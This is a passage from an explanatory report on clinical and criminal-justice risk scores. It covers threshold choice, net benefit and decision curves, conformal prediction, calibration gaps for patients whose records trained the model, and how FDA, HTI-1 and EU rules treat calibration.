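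A dataset of scores and outcomes shows how many errors each threshold produces, but not how bad each kind of error is. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* with ADNEX, an ovarian-tumour model. They estimate that severe illness or death follows in 95% of women whose cancer the model misses, 15% of women whose cancer it detects and 5% of women who have unnecessary surgery. The benefit of detecting a cancer (B) is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of unnecessary surgery (H) is 5, and the threshold is H/(H + B) = 5/85, or about 6%. The threshold that misclassified the fewest women in their data was 31%.

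Their reported sensitivities and specificities, applied to 1,000 women of whom 410 have cancer, give roughly these results:

| Rule | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations | Misclassified women | Severe illness or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate at 6% or more | 8 | 230 | 238 | 80 |
| Operate at 31% or more | 49 | 89 | 138 | 105 |
| Operate on everyone | 0 | 590 | 590 | 91 |

The 31% threshold results in 100 fewer errors than the 6% threshold but leaves about 25 more women dead or severely ill. On these estimates of harm, it is even worse than operating on everyone, because counting errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary operation.

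Youden's J is a common and seemingly neutral default for setting a threshold. It is sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags) plus specificity (the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag) minus 1. The analyst calculates J at every threshold and picks the threshold where it is highest. Youden wrote that the index assumes false positives are as undesirable as false negatives. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only if exactly half the population has the condition.

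If P is the prevalence and TP and TN are the shares of the population that are true positives and true negatives, then

J = TP / P + TN / (1 − P) − 1

Each extra true positive raises J in proportion to 1/P, and each extra true negative raises it in proportion to 1/(1 − P). J therefore gives a detected case (1 − P)/P times the weight of an avoided false alarm. Putting that ratio into the threshold formula gives t = P, so with calibrated scores, maximising J means treating everyone whose risk is above average.

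Setting a threshold by maximizing Youden's J treats one missed case as equal to three false alarms when prevalence is 25%, and to a third of a false alarm when it is 75%. Dutta and colleagues compared several definitions of sepsis, with rates ranging from 2.9% under the broadest to 1.2% under the narrowest. At those rates, one missed case counts as much as 33 and 82 false alarms, respectively, although the choice of definition does not change how antibiotics affect a patient. Smits doubts that an oncologist would weigh a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

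Smits objects only to using J by default. In a population where a disease is rare, a positive screening result may lead only to a doctor's visit, so it makes sense to count a missed case as far worse than a false alarm. Where the disease is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, and it can be reasonable to count a false alarm as worse than a missed case.

J can also be nearly flat around its maximum. In the ADNEX data, it is about 0.73 at thresholds of both 20% and 31%, although a 20% threshold implies that detecting a cancer is worth four unnecessary operations, and a 31% threshold implies that it is worth about two. Small changes in the sample could move the maximum from one threshold to the other. Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of thresholds, which researchers can set by asking how many false positives people would accept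 to find one true case. Every cutoff implies such a ratio, even if no one has stated it, including the cutoffs between risk categories in court tools.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Two tools can be hard to compare when one ranks patients better and the other is better calibrated. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that puts both qualities on one scale. They start from the idea that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. Since H/B = t/(1 − t), the threshold itself supplies the weight:

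net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, and treating everyone has a net benefit of P − (1 − P) · t/(1 − t). A decision curve plots the net benefit of the tool and of these two default strategies against the threshold.

The 1,000 patients in the earlier worked example had scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, with observed frequencies of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.50. Treating patients whose scores reach the threshold gives:

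| Threshold | Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit of tool | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 173 | 827 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 125 | 275 | 0.056 | −0.034 |
| 0.28 | 400 | 125 | 275 | 0.018 | −0.149 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.017 | −0.378 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −0.025 | −1.068 |

A net benefit of 0.056 is equivalent to finding 56 true cases per 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. At a threshold of 0.05, the tool flags everyone, so it adds nothing. At 0.60, using it is worse than treating no one.

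*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives exact conditions for both kinds of failure. A tool beats treating no one if the observed frequency of the outcome is above the threshold among the patients it flags, and it beats treating everyone if that frequency is below the threshold among the patients it does not flag. In the last row of the table, half of the flagged patients had the outcome, which is too few to justify a treatment that requires a 60% risk.

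A tool whose scores are too high therefore tends to do worse than treating no one, particularly at thresholds above the prevalence, while one whose scores are too low tends to do worse than treating everyone, particularly at thresholds below it. Van Calster and Vickers (2015) produced both failures in simulations in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*. The imaginary heart-attack model whose probabilities are 20 times too low could never give a score above 5%, so at a threshold of 10% no patient would qualify for treatment.

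*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites a study in which the Framingham score overestimated risk for UK patients, making it worse than a default strategy at thresholds of about 20% (the traditional cutoff) and above.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting medium-to-giant coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease* (2026) reports a more severe error, with scores about 18 times too high on average because the developers had oversampled children with aneurysms to train the model. Changing the intercept brought the ratio of observed to expected events to 1.00, but the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00. The recalibrated model did better than both treating everyone and treating no one at thresholds from 1% to 28%. Above 28% it was no better than treating no one, and it still overestimated the higher risks.

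A tool can beat both defaults without making the best use of its scores. At a threshold of 0.28 in the worked example, the tool recommends treating the 300 patients with a score of 0.3, although their observed frequency is only 0.25. Its net benefit is still positive because the 100 patients in the top group make up for the loss. Not treating those 300 patients would raise the net benefit from 0.018 to 0.031.

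Mishra and colleagues prove more generally that, if risk rises with the score, a tool has the highest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. Of the three corrections fitted to these patients earlier, Platt scaling and isotonic regression move the score of 0.3 below 0.28 and achieve the higher net benefit. Temperature scaling moves it to 0.287 and changes no decisions. Mishra and colleagues propose fitting the correction mainly to patients whose risks are near the threshold. This makes the estimate less precise, because the other patients contribute little to it.

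A well-calibrated score is guaranteed to give a net benefit at least as high as treating everyone or treating no one, but only on average across the whole population. In the earlier subgroup example, patients in group B with a calibrated score of 0.2 had an actual risk of 0.36. At a threshold of 0.25, the hospital would treat none of them, although group B would be better off if the hospital treated everyone in the group.

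Net benefit also depends on whether the threshold suits the action. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) describes a treatment so cheap and safe that everyone should have it. If a guideline nevertheless sets a high threshold, a model that overestimates risk will produce better results than a calibrated one, because more people get treated.

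*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of in-hospital mortality in neurocritical care* (2026) illustrates the opposite danger. At the threshold tested in outside data, nearly 70% of the patients classified as at high risk of death survived to leave hospital. That rate of false alarms might be acceptable for choosing patients to monitor more closely. The researchers warn against using the threshold to limit treatment or withdraw life support, because their decision curves did not count the harm of wrongly predicting that someone will die.

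### Thresholds when the size of the error is known

A hospital may expect its scores to be off by up to five percentage points without knowing in which direction. Rothblum and Yona asked which threshold minimises the worst-case regret, the largest possible loss of net benefit compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

For a patient whose true risk is q, treatment changes expected utility by (B + H)(q − t). Suppose the score s is within α of the true risk. If the doctor treats, the worst case is a true risk of s − α, with a loss proportional to t − s + α. If the doctor does not treat, the worst case is a true risk of s + α, with a loss proportional to s + α − t. These losses are equal at s = t, so the ordinary threshold still minimizes the worst-case loss.

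The symmetry fails near zero because a true risk cannot be negative. If the score s is below the possible error α, the worst loss from treating is proportional to the threshold t, and the two losses are equal at s = 2t − α. With a threshold of 4% and a possible error of five points, the doctor should treat from a score of 3%. If the threshold is at or below α/2, the doctor should treat everyone. The same reasoning raises thresholds near 100%, but those between α and 1 − α do not change. The 10% threshold from the first example therefore stays at 10%, even though scores that were five points too high caused a loss there. A hospital that knows whether its scores are too high or too low can do better by correcting them.

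The adjustment is larger if the hospital knows only the ECE, because an average error of five points allows much larger errors in small groups. For t below α, the best threshold becomes 1 + α − α/t, or the lowest possible score if that value is negative. With t = 4% and α = 5%, the value is negative, so the hospital should treat almost everyone.

Rothblum and Yona tested the method on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. A model trained on patients in general was much less well calibrated for those who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse for them than using no model. Assuming an expected calibration error of 0.2 and adjusting the threshold effectively removed that harm. But when a model had plenty of training data, assuming such a large error made it much less useful. The version based on the maximum calibration error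 often did worse than no adjustment. The largest errors were in the few patients with high scores, and adjusting for them changed decisions about patients with low scores.

### Handing cases to a person

Some tools answer when their confidence is high and pass the case to a person when it is low. Breast-screening software in Germany, for example, has separate thresholds for scans that look normal and scans that look suspicious. If a wrong answer causes a loss of E, a human review causes a loss of R, and the reviewer is always right, the tool should answer when (1 − confidence) · E is less than R, which means the threshold is 1 − R/E. If the loss from an error is 50 times the loss from a review, the threshold is 98%. If the reviewer is wrong in 1% of cases, it falls to 97%.

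This calculation requires calibrated confidence. Developers can instead count errors directly on held-out cases. In an invented test on 1,000 electrocardiograms, the results might be:

| Tool answers at | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Cases handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 300 | 0 | 0% | 700 |
| 95% or more | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 400 |
| 80% or more | 850 | 39 | 4.6% | 150 |
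| Any confidence | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% | 0 |

A higher threshold reduces errors but leaves more work for people. The first row shows no errors in 300 cases at scores of 99% or more, but a tool with a small error rate could produce that result by chance. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 1%. In the second row, nine errors in 600 cases give an upper bound of about 2.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

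The bound holds if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these cases. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 candidate rules each answer a different set of 300 cases, and each has a true error rate of 1%. Each rule has a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one makes none is 63%. If the developer chose a rule because it made no errors, the reported upper bound would be 1%, even though the rule was chosen for a lucky result. Thresholds on a single score share many of their cases, so the effect is usually smaller, but an unadjusted bound is still unreliable.

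Zwart (2026) explains in *Conformal Tradeoffs* that when a developer uses the same cases to set the threshold and count errors, the two are not independent, so the count no longer follows the binomial distribution that the bound assumes. Zwart's solution is to set the threshold on one set of cases and count errors on a separate audit set. A developer with only one set can divide the 5% risk of a false assurance among the candidate thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each would need about 600 error-free cases, rather than 300, to support a bound of 1%.

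### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee. The tool gives a set of answers instead of one, and the set should contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the common "split" version, the developer takes n labelled cases not used in training and calculates a number for each that measures how poorly the right answer fitted the model, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The developer sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and, for 90% coverage, uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose number is no higher than the cutoff.

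With 99 cases, the cutoff is the 90th smallest number. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot would get the set "pneumonia or heart failure".

The guarantee follows from exchangeability. If the new case could be swapped with any of the 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, apart from ties, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

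The 90% is an average over the possible sets of calibration cases as well as over new patients, but a hospital calibrates once and then uses the same cutoff for everyone. With 99 calibration cases and continuous scores, that cutoff has a 46% chance of covering fewer than 90% of future patients. Zwart's correction limits this risk by making the cutoff stricter. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, the hospital would have to use the 95th smallest number instead of the 90th.

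Coverage also does not determine how often the tool commits to one answer, or how often that answer is wrong. Three invented tools that answer yes or no in 1,000 cases show how much this can vary:

| Tool | One answer, right | One answer, wrong | Both answers | No answer | Coverage | Error rate among single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 90% | 20% |
| B | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
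| C | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0% |

If a person reviews every case in which the tool does not give exactly one answer, half of tool A's cases need review, and the tool is wrong in a fifth of the rest. With tool C, a tenth of the cases need review, and the tool makes no errors in the rest. A hospital has to measure these rates separately on audit cases, as Zwart recommends.

Coverage can also be high overall but zero for patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a tool that always gives the set "no sepsis" has 98% coverage and misses every case. Zwart sets a separate cutoff for each true outcome, so that the guarantee applies separately to patients with and without the condition. The guarantee is an average over each group and may not hold for subgroups within it. It also requires future cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the trained model. If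 they are not, adding more calibration cases of the same kind will not restore the guarantee.

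## Why held-out calibration can miss people in the training data

A patient-wise split keeps patients whose records were used for training out of the test set. A hospital may still use the tool on those patients, so even a correct calibration result may hold for only some of the patients the tool is used on.

### The size of the error

Consider all the deployed cases with the same score s. Let r₀ be the frequency of the outcome among non-contributors, r₁ the frequency among contributors, and w the contributors' share of these cases. The frequency in deployment is

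(1 − w) · r₀ + w · r₁

A patient-separated test set contains only non-contributors, so it estimates r₀. The deployed frequency differs from r₀ by

w · (r₁ − r₀)

In an invented example, a sepsis tool gives 1,000 deployed cases a score of 2%:

| Group | Cases scored 2% | Sepsis cases | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contributors | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Contributors | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |

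The held-out test would confirm the 2% score, which would be correct for the 600 non-contributors. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 2.5%, the hospital would treat none of the 1,000. The contributors would have been better off with treatment, and so would the group as a whole, because its average risk is 3.2%.

Testing more patients does not help. With 10,000 test patients at this score, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The tool would look precisely calibrated, but the interval would exclude the frequency in deployment.

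The share w can vary from score to score. If contributors make up 25% of all deployed cases but receive a score of 2% twice as often as non-contributors, they make up 0.25 × 2 / (0.25 × 2 + 0.75), or 40%, of the cases at that score. A tool that wrongly lowers contributors' scores therefore raises their share of the low-scoring cases, which doctors are least likely to investigate.

When w is small, the problem barely changes the average. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2026), in *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality*, split data on covid-19 patients by hospital visit instead of by patient. They repeated the split 1,000 times and found that, on average, 4.2% of the test data came from patients who also appeared in the training set. With that share of contributors, the deployed frequency in the example would be 2.13%, which a hospital would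 struggle to tell from 2%, even though the contributors would still have a 5% risk. In breast screening, where the same women return regularly, w could be far larger. It also rises whenever a hospital retrains a model on its recent patients, because some of them will soon return.

### Why contributors' scores could be wrong

This matters only if r₁ differs from r₀. It might, because models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, and a person's later records resemble the earlier ones.

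Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, studied the first effect by comparing expected calibration error (ECE) on training and test cases. In one experiment, they trained a neural network with 100 passes over 10,000 small synthetic images of cars and trucks. Early in training, ECE was below 0.05 on both sets, although the network still misclassified more than 20% of test images. Later, training ECE fell towards zero while test ECE rose almost to the test error rate.

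This happens because the network's confidence eventually approaches 100% for nearly every image. That matches its accuracy on the training images, which it now classifies correctly. If it is just as confident on new images but gets 10% of them wrong, the ECE on new images is about 0.10.

In every architecture that Carrell and colleagues tried, expected calibration error (ECE) differed less between the training and test sets than the error rate did. The ECE difference was close to zero for a network that received fresh images throughout training. A clinical model trained on plenty of data with little repetition may therefore be about as well calibrated for people in its training data as for anyone else.

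Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, give a mathematical account of the gap. A case's margin is the amount by which the model's raw output for the correct class exceeds its output for the strongest rival. Let m be the smallest margin that a slight change to the input could produce. With K classes, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of e⁻ᵐ

Training pushes up the margins of the training cases, which eventually forces their expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero, but nothing does the same for new cases. A new case that the model gets wrong has a negative margin m, so e⁻ᵐ is above 1 and the bound allows a large error. When a small image network was trained with an algorithm called Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero but test ECE stayed high. Training ECE also rose partway through training before it fell, whereas Carrell and colleagues had found it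 low throughout.

These experiments used small images, and evidence from clinical data often concerns discrimination rather than calibration. One example is a forest of 15,000 decision trees in *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*. Its AUROC was 0.94 on its training cases but 0.60 when the researchers scored each case using only trees not trained on it.

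Calibration error does not have to differ between training and test data. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that it is similar on both if the training method makes the model behave similarly on both, in a sense the paper defines formally. One way to pursue this is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model.

These results all compare training records with strangers' records, so they don't cover a new record from someone who contributed to the training data. Knolle and colleagues propose that such a record can act as a partial cue for a memorised one and shift the prediction towards the patient's earlier state of health. They detected this shift in all four of their datasets. In the sepsis example, a model that had not been trained on a contributor's healthy records might correctly give her a score of 5%. If memorisation cut the odds by about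 60%, her score would be about 2%.

### When the past is good evidence

Past health does help to predict present health, so a shift towards it could also make a score more accurate. Take returning patients who were healthy in their earlier records and whose new records alone would give a score of 5%. Memorisation lowers the score to 2%. Whether the change helps depends on their true risk, given their healthy past:

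| True risk | Error of a 5% score | Error of a 2% score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 points too high | none |
| 3.5% | 1.5 points too high | 1.5 points too low |
| 5% | none | 3 points too low |

A history of good health might justify the lower score for a chronic disease that usually shows up early, but it is weaker evidence against a broken bone or a sudden infection.

Ordinary training has no step that makes memorisation shift a patient's score by the right amount. Memorisation is a by-product of fitting old records, and developers choose between versions of a model by testing them on held-out patients, whose records the model has not memorised. If the model already receives past diagnoses as an input, memorisation may cause the same evidence to be counted twice. A developer who wants the score to reflect a patient's history can supply that history as an input for everyone and check the result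 on held-out patients.

Missed diagnoses do not by themselves prove miscalibration, because a patient's medical history is evidence about their current health. In simulations by Knolle and colleagues, models trained on patients' earlier records missed more conditions that were new to those patients, but did better when the patients' health had not changed. A perfectly calibrated tool that used medical history as an input could produce the same pattern, because it would give lower scores to people who had been healthy, including the few who had just fallen ill. Judging calibration for people in the training data requires counting how many of those with a given score had the outcome.

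Even in that count, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 400 contributors each have a score of 2%. Healthy records lowered the score from a correct 5% for 100 of them, and past illness raised it from a correct 1% for the other 300. The expected number of cases is 5 + 3 = 8, which is 2% of 400. So r₁ equals r₀ and the formula gives an error of zero, although the score is too low for 100 people and too high for 300.

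### The dispute over splitting by record or by person

A test set can include some of the people who contributed training data. A random split by record does this automatically, but researchers disagreed in 2017 about whether such a split is ever a sound test.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that a tool for diagnosing new patients should be tested on data split by person. They imagine a tool that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with the disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person has ten records and the developer splits the records at random, the tool can identify each person by speed, and its accuracy is 100%. Its accuracy is only about 50% if the developer splits the records by person.

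The same effect appeared in real data from 30 people carrying smartphones, where the task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. With data from only two people, splitting by record gave an error rate of 2%, and splitting by person gave 27%. In a simulation, the difference shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to identify.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 studies that made clinical predictions from phone or wearable sensor data, 28 of which had split their data by record. Among the studies that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with a split by record and 13.0% with a split by person. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

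In *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) trained the same network to estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse signal, using three ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. The standard deviation of its errors was 23.1 mmHg when they split the data by patient. It fell to 16.2 mmHg when separate recordings from one patient could appear in both sets, and to 8.0 mmHg when overlapping ten-second windows from one recording could appear in both.

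*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two reviewers of the paper by Saeb and colleagues, along with the researchers' reply. Max Little objected that a split by person can make a model look worse than it is. If measurements cluster by person, leaving someone out means testing the model on a distribution that its training data lack. He saw the reliance on identity as a confounding problem that developers should fix at its source. For example, if all the healthy participants were younger than the sick ones, a model could rely on signs of age, and a split by person would not prevent it.

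Gaël Varoquaux thought the choice of how to split the data should depend on how people will use the tool. For diagnosing new patients, the relevant error is an average over people, and all of a person's records belong on one side of the split. For a prognosis that draws on a patient's known past, the relevant error is conditional on that patient, and the patient's earlier records belong in the training set and later ones in the test set. Saeb and colleagues agreed that some tools need data from the same patient, but they rejected a random split by record even for those tools, because it lets a model use a patient's later records to predict an earlier state.

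Saeb and colleagues defended splitting by person by arguing that a participant the algorithm has not seen is, for practical purposes, indistinguishable from people in the population who are not in the study. That is a good reason to trust the estimate of r₀, but the argument does not cover people who were in the study and later become patients again.

Splitting by record does not estimate their risk properly either. Moorman and colleagues call the overlap in their data a limitation but add that it reflects clinical practice, since hospitals often apply a model to several admissions of the same patient. But the amount of overlap depends on the split and on how many records each patient has. If every patient has five records and a developer puts each record into training with a probability of 60%, a test record has a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of coming from a contributor. Few hospitals will have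 that share of contributors among their patients. Some training records will also be later than the test record, and others will come from the same illness, before the patient's health has had time to change.

*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of minipigs, says that running both splits is best practice because one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. For calibration in a mixed population, the true value may not lie between the two results. In the sepsis example, a split by record could also give 2% if most of the contributors' test records showed no change in their health, and both tests would then miss the deployed frequency of 3.2%.

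Both methods remain in use. A systematic review, *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, describes two studies that split pooled observations at random and one that kept each participant's observations together. Another study did not report whether it had separated participants.

### Testing contributors separately

To estimate r₁, a developer needs later records from known contributors. A split by person combined with a split by date can provide them. The developer assigns patients at random to a training group or a held-out group, trains the model on the training group's records from before a cutoff date, and then scores records from after that date for everyone. The results at a score of 2% might look like this, again with invented numbers:

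| Source of the later records | Cases scored 2% | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Held-out patients with earlier records | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| Patients with no earlier records | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |

People who return to a hospital may be sicker than newcomers whether or not their records were used to train the model, so comparing contributors with newcomers alone would be misleading. The fair comparison is with held-out patients who also have earlier records. Returning patients were selected at random for the training data, so apart from sampling error, the difference of 2.5 points comes from being in that data. An ordinary held-out test that pooled the two groups of non-contributors would find 80 events in 4,000 cases, or 2%, and the score would appear correct.

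With 2,000 cases in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 2.5-point difference is about 1.2 points. With 200 in each, it is 3.7 points, which is too wide to show that contributors differ. The margin is wider still when several records come from the same patient, because they carry less information than the same number of records from different patients.

The developer should also divide contributors by whether their training records showed the condition, because errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out. Knolle and colleagues warn that a trial would probably reach the wrong conclusions about contributors if it did not separate out new conditions, since patients often return in unchanged health. Separating out new conditions suits a study of missed diagnoses, but calibration groups have to be based on past records alone. Everyone who returns with a new condition has the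 outcome by definition, so the observed frequency in that group would be 100% at every score.

Someone also has to keep a list of contributors. Knolle and colleagues note that sharing such information with healthcare providers could compromise privacy. A hospital that supplied the training data could keep the list itself and publish only the counts. The developer must also release the same model that passed the test, because retraining it on everyone's records before release would leave no returning non-contributors from the original data for comparison.

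Ordinary recalibration cannot replace separate testing. A correction fitted to held-out patients would leave the 2% score in the first sepsis example unchanged. One fitted to the deployed mixture would raise it to 3.2% for everyone, 1.2 percentage points too high for non-contributors and 1.8 too low for contributors. The developer also cannot use the contributors' original training records, because the model fits those unusually well. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that fitting a correction to the samples used to train the classifier introduces bias.

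### Why conformal guarantees fail for contributors

The conformal guarantee relies on exchangeability, which can hold between the calibration patients and a new patient who has never contributed data. It could also have held for a training-data contributor before training, when chance determined who would be in the training group and who would be in the calibration group. After training, the model depends on the contributor's records but not on those of the calibration patients, so the contributor is no longer exchangeable with them.

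The earlier patient's set was "pneumonia or heart failure", with a cutoff of 15%. If the training data had included this patient's records of earlier pneumonia, memorisation could have raised the probability of pneumonia from 70% to 80% and lowered that of heart failure from 20% to 12%. The set would then contain only pneumonia. If the patient had heart failure this time, the tool would have excluded the right answer.

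If coverage is c₀ for non-contributors and c₁ for contributors, and w is now the contributors' share of all deployed cases, overall coverage is (1 − w) · c₀ + w · c₁. For example, if coverage is 90% for non-contributors and 80% for contributors, and w is 40%, overall coverage is 86%. Contributors could have coverage above 90% if most of them return in unchanged health, but the guarantee sets no minimum for their coverage.

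Zwart's separate cutoffs for patients with and without a condition would not solve this, because non-contributors supply the calibration cases for both cutoffs. A developer could instead use contributors' later records to set a cutoff for them. The guarantee would then cover future contributors who are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, but the hospital would have to know which patients are contributors to apply the right cutoff.

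## What regulations and product documents require and disclose

None of the main rules on medical or criminal-justice software requires a tool's scores to match observed frequencies within a set margin, such as five percentage points. In general, the maker has to choose measures of performance, justify them and report the results. The rules differ in how much of that information reaches the doctor or judge who reads the score.

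### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before they go on sale. Its most detailed recommendations on scores are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding document that the agency's website still listed as a draft in July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its "B-list" of documents that the agency intended to publish "as resources permit" by the end of September 2026.

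In its draft guidance, FDA recommends that makers explain "any calibration of the model output", meaning any recalibration during development, and how they chose their thresholds. For tools that give a continuous risk score, it suggests evaluation methods including a calibration plot, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and decision curve analysis. These correspond to three of the four measures and plots that Van Calster and colleagues consider essential. But the wording is looser for prognostic tools, which "may need" calibration analysis "and/or" discrimination analysis, so a maker could argue that a good area under the ROC curve is enough.

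The draft lists the AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, all with confidence intervals, as examples of performance measures for the product label, but it does not list calibration. A hospital could therefore learn from the label that 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, but not how often sepsis occurred at a score of 12. Under the draft, the label should also explain what the output means, so a maker would at least have to state whether a score of 12 is supposed to mean a 12% risk.

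FDA lets the maker choose the standard for success, but the maker should set it before the study and justify it clinically. The confidence interval should then meet the standard, not just the estimate. For example, if the maker set a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio of observed to expected events, a result of 1.05 with an interval from 0.7 to 1.5 would fail, even though the estimate is close to the ideal value of 1. The same tool could pass if the maker had set only a minimum AUROC.

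The maker also chooses the alert threshold, and sometimes hospitals can change it. When they can, FDA recommends that the label explain when each setting is appropriate, how users can tell which one is active, and how the software performs at each.

Some tools reject poor-quality inputs, which may be the hardest cases. FDA suggests a worst-case check that counts every rejected input as an error. For example, if a tool rejects 100 of 1,000 skin photographs and gets 45 of the other 900 wrong, its error rate is 5%. Counting the rejected photographs as errors raises it to 14.5%.

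Calibration can also change after release, for example when a disease becomes more common. The FDA recommends that makers monitor performance, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan in 510(k) applications, which seek clearance based on a device's similarity to one already on the market.

### Software that avoids review or changes after it

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition is that the software does not analyse medical images or certain signals. Another, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they need not rely primarily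 on it.

Independent review is a weak safeguard against miscalibration. A doctor may see that a sepsis score rose because of a fast heart rate and a high white-cell count, and agree that both matter. But the doctor can't tell from that explanation whether the risk is 12% or 6%, because calibration can only be checked in a group of patients.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency now interprets the four conditions. It replaced a 2022 version under which software that gave a probability or score for a specific disease generally counted as a device. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew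 its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing the new guidance. Makers of software outside the device rules do not have to show FDA evidence of calibration.

Makers of reviewed devices can get future changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on this for AI devices. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their possible effects. A plan might provide for yearly recalibration, with a limit set by the maker on the remaining error. If a plan allows retraining on recent patients, each update can also add people to the training data who later return as patients.

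For tools built on generative AI, the agency has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no regulatory expectations. The paper proposes to assess these tools partly as medicine assesses doctors, first with tests of knowledge and safety and then with evidence from clinical conditions. It also ranks risk by what a tool does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper treats a function that gives only a risk score differently from one that strongly directs an action. In practice, a risk score can also direct an action, as when a hospital gives antibiotics to everyone who scores 10% or more.

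### Disclosure through health-record software

A separate US rule, the health-technology regulation HTI-1, covers some tools that the FDA does not review. Since January 2025, it has required makers of certified health-record software to give users specific facts about the predictive tools they supply. These include the intended use, the criteria for including patients in the training data, and how relevant those data are to the setting where the tool will be used. They also include measures of "validity" and fairness, both in test data from the same source as the training data and in data from elsewhere.

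The rule doesn't define validity as calibration, so a maker can fill the validity field with an AUROC. The rule also sets no minimum performance. Hospital staff who use the software can see the required information, called a "model card", but the maker has to publish only a summary of how it manages risks. In December 2025 the responsible federal office proposed removing the model card requirement.

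### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, which include much medical software and several uses in policing and courts. Four of its articles bear directly on scores:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.
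- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where applicable, help users interpret the output.
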